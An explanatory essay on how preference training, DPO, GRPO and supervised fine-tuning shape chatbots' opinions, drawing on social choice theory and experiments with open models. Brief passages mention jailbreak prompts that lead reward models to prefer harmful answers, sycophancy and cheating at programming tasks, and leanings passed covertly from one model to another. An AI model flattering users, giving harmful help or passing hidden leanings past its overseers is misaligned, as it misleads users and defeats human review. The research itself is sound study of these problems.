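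They also found that pooling works well when the disagreement is random noise that affects every answer in the same way, because the fitted scores then rank the answers by average benefit. This assumption suits labellers who misread a prompt or get tired, but it poorly describes people who disagree about what a sister is owed, because their differences depend on what the answer says.

### Preference collapse

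In the 60/40 example, the fine-tuned model was equally likely to give either answer. Xiao and colleagues examined cases where it already favours one. Under the RLHF objective, the final odds between two answers are the starting odds multiplied by e^(d/β). Suppose the fine-tuned model reproached the user 99 times in 100. At β = 1, the labellers' 60/40 preference for reassurance multiplies the odds of reassurance by 1.5, so the trained model reassures the user only about 1.5% of the time, and the majority's view almost disappears.

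The cause is the KL penalty, which pulls the new model towards the old one and so carries over the old one's imbalance. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, and they show that it can occur even with a perfect reward model. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same family doesn't remove it. A smaller β loosens the hold of the starting model but exaggerates the labellers' majority. In this example β = 0.08 would happen to give the correct 60%, but another prompt with different starting odds would need a different value, and developers use one β for many prompts. (Halpern and colleagues use "preference collapse" more broadly, for any narrowing of a model's answers under strong optimisation.)

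Xiao and colleagues also looked for such imbalances in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated pairs of answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The starting model very often gave nearly all the weight to one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length is one likely reason, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one.

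A large difference in probability between two texts is weaker evidence about a model's opinions than it may seem. A model can reproach someone in thousands of different wordings, and the chance that it reproaches them is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. Two texts that give opposite verdicts may therefore differ in probability by a factor of a million even when the verdicts themselves are about equally likely.

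The proposed fix replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. Training then maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x), and the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r(x, y). If there are two answers and their rewards differ by 0.405, the model gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 60% and the other 40%, regardless of the starting model's probabilities.

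With the first version, the smaller model produced gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is token by token, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Almost all strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model's scores for them are unreliable. A second version applied the bonus only to answers that the starting model already considered reasonably likely. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, it reduced the mismatch between the chat model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on the researchers' measure. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Entropy, one standard measure of variety, fell.

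If the model perfectly matched the split in labellers' opinions, two people who described the same missed wedding could get opposite verdicts by chance, and neither would know that the other verdict had been almost as likely. Xiao and colleagues want this matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, which would include most quarrels.

### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

Another approach is to change the reward model so that it predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to do this, with a narrow range where labellers agree and a wide one where they are divided. They tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The training data did not show which standard each rater had used. On a scale where 1 means that hidden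 context has no effect, one type of model scored 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined score showed that the method had detected the raters' different standards.

A developer can then use the bottom of the range as the reward, so an answer scores well only if hardly anyone would hate it. The researchers tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. With the cautious scoring, the better of the two new models made this mistake for 13.4%. It picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time, two percentage points below the ordinary model.

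That is a small loss in exchange for protection against jailbreaks. The loss could be larger for the wedding question, because people disagree about every clear verdict and cautious scoring would mark them all down. A reply with no verdict would probably score highest. The range of scores also shows that people disagree, but not who disagrees or why.

Separate reward models for different groups would keep more of that information. Halpern and colleagues describe several versions, in which developers usually group raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices and train one reward model for each group. The chat system can then show several answers, combine them into a consensus statement, pick the one that suits the user's group, or choose one at random.

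Sorting people into types requires records of who gave which label. InstructGPT's rankings in principle held some of this information, since each labeller ranked several answers at a time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. The standard loss, however, ignores which comparisons came from the same person.

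The greater drawback of fitting a model to each user is social. Halpern and colleagues warn that it could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. In a family quarrel, for example, the user and the sister could each consult a model that shares their own outlook, and each hear that the other is to blame. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals could come into conflict. They also note that some bodies, such as a national government, may need one system for everybody.

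### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues argue that if training a reward model amounts to holding an election, developers should choose the voting rule deliberately. The relevant field is social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They show how much the rule can matter with an example of 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
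|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place rankings, elects A. Ranked pairs starts from the head-to-head results. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the method breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest victory, which makes B the winner. All three are respectable rules that people have studied for decades.

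No rule avoids this problem completely. In the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any method of combining rankings that meets three reasonable conditions makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always decide the result. The method must always produce a consistent ranking, it must put A above B if everybody does, and its ordering of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. In practice designers give up the last condition. Borda's rule also breaks it, which is why the presence of answer C could change whether A or B ranked higher.

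Conitzer and colleagues propose replacing the single labeller in RLHF with a jury. Each member ranks the answers, a published rule combines the rankings, and the reward model trains on the result. They also propose training a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combining the predictions for a representative sample of the public. The chat system could also list a few typical answers. Juries multiply the cost of every label, and the cheaper predicted ratings depend on guessing a person's judgement from their characteristics.

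Raters who know how their scores will be combined may also exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects the other two raters to give it 6. If the system takes the average, an honest rating produces 5, while a rating of 0 produces 4, which is closer to what this person wants. Taking the median would remove this incentive, since it stays at 6 either way. But when raters rank answers instead of scoring them, every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives someone a reason to misreport.

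A more recent proposal, which Halpern and colleagues describe as Nash learning from human feedback, does without a single score. It trains the chat model to produce answers that people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. When majority preferences form a cycle, the model divides its answers among the options in that cycle. The method also has the best possible guarantee against losing average benefit among methods that use only anonymous comparisons. But when one answer beats every other in a direct contest, the unrestrained method always gives that answer. For the three wedding replies, that answer is A, so the 40% who ranked A last don't get even the compromise that Borda would have given them.

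### Whether an average of raters is a fair standard

Mathematics can show which rule a training method follows, but not that labellers' combined preferences are a proper standard for judging someone's conduct.

The case for combining rankings is partly practical. One labeller may have an odd view of weddings, and a group is less likely to miss something important. Conitzer and colleagues expect input from more people to make systems fairer and easier for the public to accept. A broadly acceptable answer is also a reasonable aim for a product that people in many countries use. Advice that most people would find acceptable may help someone with a family quarrel more than the firm opinion of a narrow majority.

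Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a philosophical paper, not the textbook of the same name), object to averaging itself. Drawing on social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things, they argue that people's social positions affect what they notice, and that the blind spots in one view often become visible only when it is compared with another. They cite primate research, where scientists overemphasised the role of males in social hierarchies until more women entered the field. Disagreement between raters can therefore indicate that a question is complex or ambiguous, and averaging it into a "pseudo consensus" discards that information.

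One proposal would have raters with different outlooks discuss and revise their judgements together. A diverse panel would write the instructions and monitor the process. Some raters could also judge as liberals and others as conservatives, so that the two sides check each other. That would do little if a single reward model then pooled the results, because the pooled score would still follow Borda's rule. The proposal needs a different way of combining the ratings, and it does include a call for developers to explore multiple reward functions.

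Barman and colleagues accept that pluralism also needs a limit. They would not let racist or sexist values guide the instructions, and they suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many countries already recognise, as a boundary. They acknowledge that it is hard to settle who decides which views are reasonable. The Declaration would do little to settle most quarrels, since people who accept all of it can still disagree about an empty seat at a wedding. They also want to give more weight to raters with relevant expertise, but family quarrels have no obvious experts.

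A statistical approach lies between averaging and open discussion. *Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory* (Carpenter, 2023) starts from a 1979 model for combining doctors' readings of medical records. That model assumes one true answer and estimates each doctor's accuracy and bias. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists introduced in 1986, allows for more than one "truth" among the people who answer. Applied to the wedding, it might identify one group of raters who consistently treat attendance as a duty and another who treat it as a choice, and it could separate both from raters who clicked at random.

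Carpenter wanted to give ChatGPT the same questionnaires that people answer and compare the results, which would measure its outlook without changing how it is trained. One reader of the post suggested fine-tuning a separate model for each cluster of raters, but also objected that better statistics would not stop people disagreeing about what is toxic. Researchers can use the theory to find the groups, but it gives them no reason to favour one group's answer over another's.

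Another reader, responding to the charge that OpenAI had given ChatGPT a slant, argued that the model became a useful product because it was made to talk like a particular kind of person, and that the developers "couldn't not choose a point of view". The point is correct, though limited. A chatbot that tells a user "only you can decide" whether to attend a family wedding has also taken a position, which anyone who thinks attendance is compulsory would reject.

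The need for some answer doesn't justify any particular one. The same hundred labellers can produce A or B depending on whether the developer takes majority votes first, so a developer who says the model reflects what people prefer hasn't explained which result they mean. A list of typical answers would avoid a single verdict, but somebody would still have to decide which opinions to include and which to put first.

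## Training experiments that vary the data and the method

In theory, preference training can exaggerate a majority's opinion or leave a fine-tuned model's earlier opinion in place. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either prediction on ChatGPT, because the company has not released the training data. Researchers have instead trained smaller open models, changing the data or the method and keeping the rest the same, to trace changes in a model's opinions to their cause.

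### How supervised fine-tuning set the models' opinions

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through post-training. The researchers adapted prompts from PRISM, a collection written by people in 75 countries, into 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and family relationships. At intervals during training, the model wrote five answers to each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

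Each base model was fine-tuned on one of two public datasets: WildChat, which consists of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, or Alpaca, which consists of tasks and answers generated by another OpenAI model. The two datasets had very different effects on answers about immigration. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and the share had almost peaked after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised neutral answers by only one point and answers in favour of immigration by 15.

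Both changes matched the training data. Among the examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The people who compiled these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions about immigration. The neutral label also included refusals to answer, which made up 62% of a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples. Only 38% gave a balanced discussion. The new models had picked up ChatGPT's tendency to decline to answer.

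Supervised fine-tuning can have this effect because a base model has no settled way of answering, and a few thousand similar examples can give it one. But the two datasets differ in both their questions and their answers, so the comparison doesn't establish which difference changed the models' opinions.

### Why preference training changed less

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard collections of preferred and rejected answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but does not compare the model with its starting version, and it largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. Most stances hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that preference training caused "minimal to no value drift".

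The opinions from fine-tuning generally persisted after preference training on UltraFeedback, but support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. Those changes were larger than the one Alpaca had produced in the Llama model's views on immigration. On abortion, support changed by 11 points or less.

This is probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these collections usually express much the same values and differ in length, tone or style. Suppose both answers to the wedding question tell the user they did nothing wrong, and the labeller prefers the warmer one. The loss depends only on how the two answers differ, so the model learns to be warmer and learns almost nothing about whether the user was wrong.

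To test this explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. In one version of the data the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version it was always the rejected one. The smallest Llama model, already fine-tuned on WildChat, changed its answers on immigration as follows:

| Method | Rise in support when the data preferred support | Rise in opposition when the data preferred opposition |
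|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 points | 8 points |
| DPO | 53 points | 46 points |
| SimPO | 15 points | 2 points |

Preference training can change a model's opinions a great deal if the paired responses express different opinions. DPO raised opposition to abortion by 90 points in a model that had been almost entirely neutral on the issue.

It is less clear how much of the difference between methods comes from the methods themselves. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. But they used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) twenty times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. PPO also had a large effect on another of their starting models, raising opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 54 points.

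In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six ordinary preference datasets for pairs of responses that clearly differed in values. They found 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values of the kind that might appear in a company's written rules. Training on the pairs for one value consistently moved models of up to 32 billion parameters towards that value. It also shifted their behaviour on other values, but the similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted how far training on one carried over to the other (the correlation was 0.05). Someone who rewards patience in a model may therefore unintentionally change its views on loyalty.

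### Mixing two groups' opinions in known proportions

Labellers disagree, so a realistic experiment needs data that contains more than one opinion. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different Liu) controlled the exact proportion of each opinion. They took multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

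The researchers used half of the questions for each pair of groups for training, each in 25 wordings. They made eleven versions of the training data, in which the share of examples where the first group's answer was correct ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each version.

The models followed five training paths, all beginning with supervised fine-tuning. One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, eight in this case, and training favours those that score above their average. In these experiments, an answer scored well if it matched the answer of one group, which the program picked at random in the chosen proportion. Except when studying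 earlier leanings, the researchers used evenly split data for every stage before the last.

They measured the result with an agreement score. If n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gave the first group's most common answer, and n₂ is the same number for the second group, then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides with each group equally often. Let p be the first group's share of the training data. The amplification score measures how far the model has gone beyond that share:

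amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5
amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

If 70% of the examples carry the Democrats' answer and the model sides with them on 85 of 100 questions, the agreement score is 0.85 and the amplification is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this over the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. A model that always sided with the larger group would average 25 points. Averaging their published figures again, over the three models and the three pairs of groups, gives:

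| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On the covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path. It also appeared with plain supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model or rankings. Part of the amplification comes from how the test counts answers. Suppose 70% of the wordings of each question carry the Democrats' answer, and the model learns to give that answer a probability of exactly 70%. The test counts only the most probable option, so it would record the Democrats' answer every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on all five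 paths, most of all for supervised fine-tuning, but did not disappear. The lower figures are probably a better guide to what users would see, since chat systems usually choose words at random according to their probabilities.

Results differed on questions that training had not covered, because the model had no answers to copy and had to infer a group's reply from other questions. The agreement score still moved towards the larger group, mostly between mixtures of 30% and 70%, and then levelled off. Even a model trained on only one group's opinions didn't reliably guess that group's opinions on new questions. On these questions, Llama's agreement score was on average 18.8 points from an even split for party and only 9.2 for education, compared with 35.5 and 37.3 on the covered questions. You can probably infer more about someone's other opinions from their party than from whether they went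 to college.

If trainers wrote many demonstrations about missed weddings, the model could give the majority's verdict on the wedding question nearly every time. It would probably still favor that verdict, but less strongly, if they wrote only about other family quarrels.

### Why reasoning reduced the amplification

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that wrote out their reasons before choosing an option. For the training examples, they had GPT-5.4 write 60 to 120 words in support of each assigned answer. The models still learned to lean towards the larger group, but they no longer exaggerated its lead. Their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data, so a model trained on a 70/30 mixture sided with the larger group on about 70% of the covered questions. The mixture also had less effect on new questions than it had without reasoning.

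The researchers' measurements of confidence suggest why. Without reasoning, a model trained on evenly split data spread its probability across the options, especially after supervised fine-tuning, and the test picked whichever option was slightly ahead. With reasoning, the models put almost all their probability on one answer by the time they gave it. They must have settled on that answer while writing their reasons, when the wording of the question can lead to an argument for either side. A minority opinion then becomes the top answer on some questions instead of a close second on all of them. This explanation fits the figures, but the experiment did not test it directly.

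Current chat models often reason before they answer, so the results without reasoning may overstate how much these models exaggerate a majority. But the reasons in this experiment were made to fit answers that the researchers had already chosen. Developers may get a different result when they train a model on its own reasoning and use a grading model's scores as the reward.

### Why DPO left earlier leanings in place

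A developer who finds that a model favours one group might try to correct it with balanced data. To test this, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned eleven copies of a Llama model on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. The copies sided with the Democrats on anywhere from none to 99% of the covered questions. The researchers then trained each copy further.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all eleven models to an even split between the parties, using data in which between 40% and 60% of the answers were Democratic. DPO on balanced data changed the models little, and correcting the most one-sided ones with DPO required data that clearly favoured the other party.

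The loss functions explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model's probabilities match the data, so if half of the examples say A and half say B, the best model gives each a probability of 50%, wherever it began. DPO measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. If half of the pairs prefer A and half prefer B, the loss is smallest when

log( π(A) / π(B) ) = log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) )

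When the rankings are evenly split between A and B, the best model under DPO keeps the starting model's odds, so if the starting model favoured A by 99 to 1, the best model does too. At β = 0.1, the value used in the experiment, about 61% of the pairs would have to prefer B before the best model became evenly split, because σ(0.1 × ln 99) ≈ 0.61. In theory, the same influence of the starting model leads to preference collapse.

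GRPO had trouble for another reason. If a model gives answer A 99% of the time, all eight of its attempts will be A in about 92% of cases. The attempts then receive the same score, so training can't favour one over another. Combining DPO with GRPO made leanings even harder to remove. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models and 8 of the 11 models from OLMo, a fully open family, could not reach an even split with any mixture of data.

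Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO and then GRPO had also shown the least amplification. A developer who chose this sequence to avoid exaggerating a majority view would find it hard to undo an existing leaning.

### How much comes from the base model

These experiments compare models before and after training, which can be misleading. If a bias appears after fine-tuning, the examples may have created it or brought out something the base model had already learned.

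Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two possibilities for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To test for it, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74%. A score above zero means the model's answer moved in the direction expected of a person. The researchers tested 32 biases this way, including stereotyping and favouring one's own group.

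The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers had previously trained OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. The researchers trained each base model on both sets, repeating each combination three times with different random settings. If the instruction data caused the biases, the models trained on Tulu-2 should have resembled one another, whichever base model they started from.

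The models' biases mostly resembled those of other models with the same base. When an algorithm sorted the models into two groups by their biases alone, the groups matched the base models with two exceptions. The pattern also appeared in models that others had made from Llama 2 and Mistral.

The same kind of training had opposite effects on the original models. One test measured whether a model judges the logic of an argument by how believable its conclusion is. Both base models scored close to zero on valid arguments. After fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. After the swap, most models built on OLMo still scored below zero and most built on T5 still scored above it, so the base model must have influenced the direction of the bias. A before-and-after comparison of T5 alone would instead suggest that Flan had created the bias.

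This limits the claim that fine-tuning creates bias, but fine-tuning can still do harm, because the bias was barely measurable before it and people use only the finished model. The models also grouped only loosely by base model, scoring 0.10 on a common measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect. Grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Because T5 and OLMo differ in internal design as well as training text, the experiment can't show which of these matters.

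Itzhak and colleagues studied errors of reasoning rather than opinions and did not test preference training, so their result is compatible with that of Bhatia and colleagues. A model may learn to be swayed by an irrelevant number from a huge amount of text, and that tendency may be hard to change, even though a few thousand examples can teach the model to decline questions about immigration.

### Which stage matters most

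The experiments suggest that supervised fine-tuning does most to set the opinions a model expresses, as long as the preference data that follows contains little disagreement about values. When the preference pairs differ sharply in values, DPO can change a model's opinions as much as fine-tuning does. Liu and colleagues used only questions that divided the two groups, which is why their preference training had large effects and training on the standard collections did not.

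Studies of other traits have found similar results. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, was mostly in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning in three open models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) tested much larger models. The researchers gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the released versions. The two sets behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, cheating at programming tasks and decisions in ethical dilemmas. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against assuming that it holds for other model families.

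This suggests that the trainers' conversations may have shaped ChatGPT's opinions more than their rankings did. That remains uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the ranked answers differed in the values they expressed. A pair in which one answer told the user to apologise and the other said they had done nothing wrong, for example, would have resembled the artificial data of Bhatia and colleagues more than the standard collections.

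### What carries over to ChatGPT

The models in the main experiments are far smaller than those behind ChatGPT today. Experiments on small models can show that a mechanism exists, and the DPO loss is calculated the same way at any size. But the numbers could be quite different in a large model, which may be better at predicting what a group of people would think about a new question. Liu and colleagues found that amplification persisted when they added general questions to the opinions, but opinions still made up a much larger share of their data than moral judgements did of InstructGPT's.

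Multiple-choice answers need no interpretation, but an option such as "somewhat agree" lacks the tone, questions and advice that make up most of what people want from a chatbot in a family quarrel. The format can also hide whatever opinions a model has. Before any further training, the base models that Liu and colleagues tested chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions, so the researchers rightly declined to treat these answers as opinions.

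Bhatia and colleagues let models answer freely, which is closer to ordinary use, but they classified each answer only as support, opposition or neutrality. A refusal therefore counted the same as a careful account of both sides, although someone asking about a sister's wedding would find them very different. Neither study asked models to judge what a particular person had done.

### Leanings that pass through unrelated answers

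Trainers could use a model's suggestions, so some of ChatGPT's training demonstrations probably contained the model's judgement as well as the trainers'. In the WildChat experiment, models trained on conversations that included ChatGPT's refusals learned to refuse, which shows one way such a judgement could spread.

Liu and colleagues found that a model can pass on a leaning to another model through answers unrelated to that leaning. They chose pairs of trained Llama models that leaned towards opposite groups and had each model answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections, which covered school mathematics, general knowledge and sentences with a missing word. Smaller "student" models then trained on these answers. In every combination the researchers tried, the student of the model that leaned towards the first group agreed with that group more than the other student did. This happened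 on questions that the original models had never trained on, and with students from three families of models. The result is a difference between two students' agreement scores, so it doesn't show that each student developed a strong opinion of its own.

Other researchers had already seen something similar and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

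That paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. This is a serious qualification, because Liu and colleagues also relied mainly on LoRA. They confirmed with full fine-tuning that models exaggerate a majority, but they did not use it to check whether teachers pass their leanings to students. If the effect depends on LoRA, it may be less of a concern for companies that adjust all of a model's parameters.

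Removing the obvious examples may not be enough either. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers examined traits such as negative emotion and confusion about the date, but not opinions about families.

The students in all these experiments learned from answers that a model had written alone, whereas ChatGPT's demonstrations involved human trainers who could reject, rewrite or ignore a model's suggestions. Trainers were best placed to catch visible opinions, such as a harsh verdict on someone who missed a wedding. If leanings can also be passed on through the answer to a sum, a trainer who checked the arithmetic and accepted the suggestion could not have noticed them.

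## Tests of reward models

If a finished chat model tends to take the user's side in family quarrels, the cause could be its base model, the demonstrations it was trained on, its preference training or the wording of the question. Testing the reward model isolates the preference training. Reinforcement learning trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, and anyone with a copy of the reward model can use it to score any answer to any prompt.

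### How a test works

A tester writes one prompt and several answers, has the reward model score each answer, and compares the scores. For the wedding question, two of the answers might be "You did nothing wrong" and "You owe her an apology", with the same length and tone. If the first scores higher, training will push the chat model towards that answer.

A chatbot is harder to question than a reward model because it may refuse, give an answer that fits none of the options, or change its answer when the tester rewords the question. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) studied reward models partly to avoid these problems. Testing a chatbot also shows only the answers it is likely to write, whereas a reward model will score even an answer that the chatbot would give once in a million tries.

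Training a reward model sets only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so testers can't reliably compare scores across prompts. If an answer to a question about a wedding scores 5 and an answer to a question about a funeral scores 3, the first answer is not necessarily better.

Researchers can run such tests only on reward models that developers have published. They usually test those that rank highly on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two answers. The best models get more than 95% of these pairs right, but two models with the same accuracy can favour very different values.

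### Llama, Gemma and the greatest thing ever

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a reward model's values depend on the language model the developer built it from, as well as on the people who ranked the answers.

Their method limits each answer to one word so that a program can score every possible reply. In earlier work, members of the team had each of two reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained both models on the same preference data, but one started from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

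To see whether this difference was general, the researchers tested ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The words came from a list that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern a person's own goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

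Llama-based models ranked agency words (about personal goals) higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words (about relationships) higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

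A second word list covered five moral themes. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. This evidence is weaker because, for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference pointed the same way whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. A model that ranks "obedience" highly in both cases may give that word high scores whatever the question.

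### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The split appeared in both the instruction-following versions and the base models, before any post-training.

They also treated the difference between the two language models as if it were a reward. As in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as the reward that would turn one model into the other. Here a high score marks a word that training would have to encourage to turn Gemma into Llama. The plain ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. If p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's, the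 score is

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

"Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time. The gap generally grew with model size.

Finally, the team trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with the same data and settings for both. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the training and then stopped shrinking. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to counter the gap. The choice between two datasets had little effect.

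Even that figure may be too low in other cases. The team's reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap with the Llama-based ones remained after more than 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved the bias.

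InstructGPT's rankings would give between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of responses. That is more than 100,000, but pairs from the same ranking overlap, so they contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons. Few of the pairs concerned moral questions.

A base model can therefore influence a chatbot through both the reward and the KL penalty, so changing the penalty alone would not remove the base model's leanings.

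The experiment scored one-word answers, so its results may not carry over to longer replies, such as advice about a wedding. A reward model that favours agency might give a higher score to "it was your decision", and one that favours communion to "ring your sister", but the experiment did not test this. The team's earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several tokens.

### Whose survey answers score highest

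Elle used questions that people had already answered. She took 493 of them from OpinionQA, with answers from 60 groups of people. For each question, seven open reward models scored every option, and a formula turned the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of option c = e^r(c) / (sum of e^r over all the options)

The next step compares these shares with a group's answers. On a scale with N options, the Wasserstein distance W measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. The match is

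alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

averaged over the questions, so 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a reward model gives the four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The shares are then 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If a group's answers split 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the alignment is 0.85.

The seven models matched some groups consistently better than others. The best-matched groups included people with incomes below $30,000, people with little formal education, Southerners, and those who named a political party other than the main two. Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal were matched worst, and the very conservative were not matched much better. The models' rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67. The rankings were very similar for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05).

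If a reward model hardly distinguishes between the options, its shares will be nearly even, and it will look most like whichever group is most divided. So the match between these reward models and poorer Southerners doesn't show that they think alike. The same effect could explain why people at both political extremes matched badly, although the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

The alignment figure also depends on how widely a model spreads its scores. In the example above, doubling every score leaves the order of the options unchanged but lowers the alignment from 0.85 to 0.70. In reinforcement learning, a developer could cancel this effect by also doubling β. This may partly explain why the choice of reward model affected the alignment figures more than the choice of group. On a second dataset, PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on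 the model.

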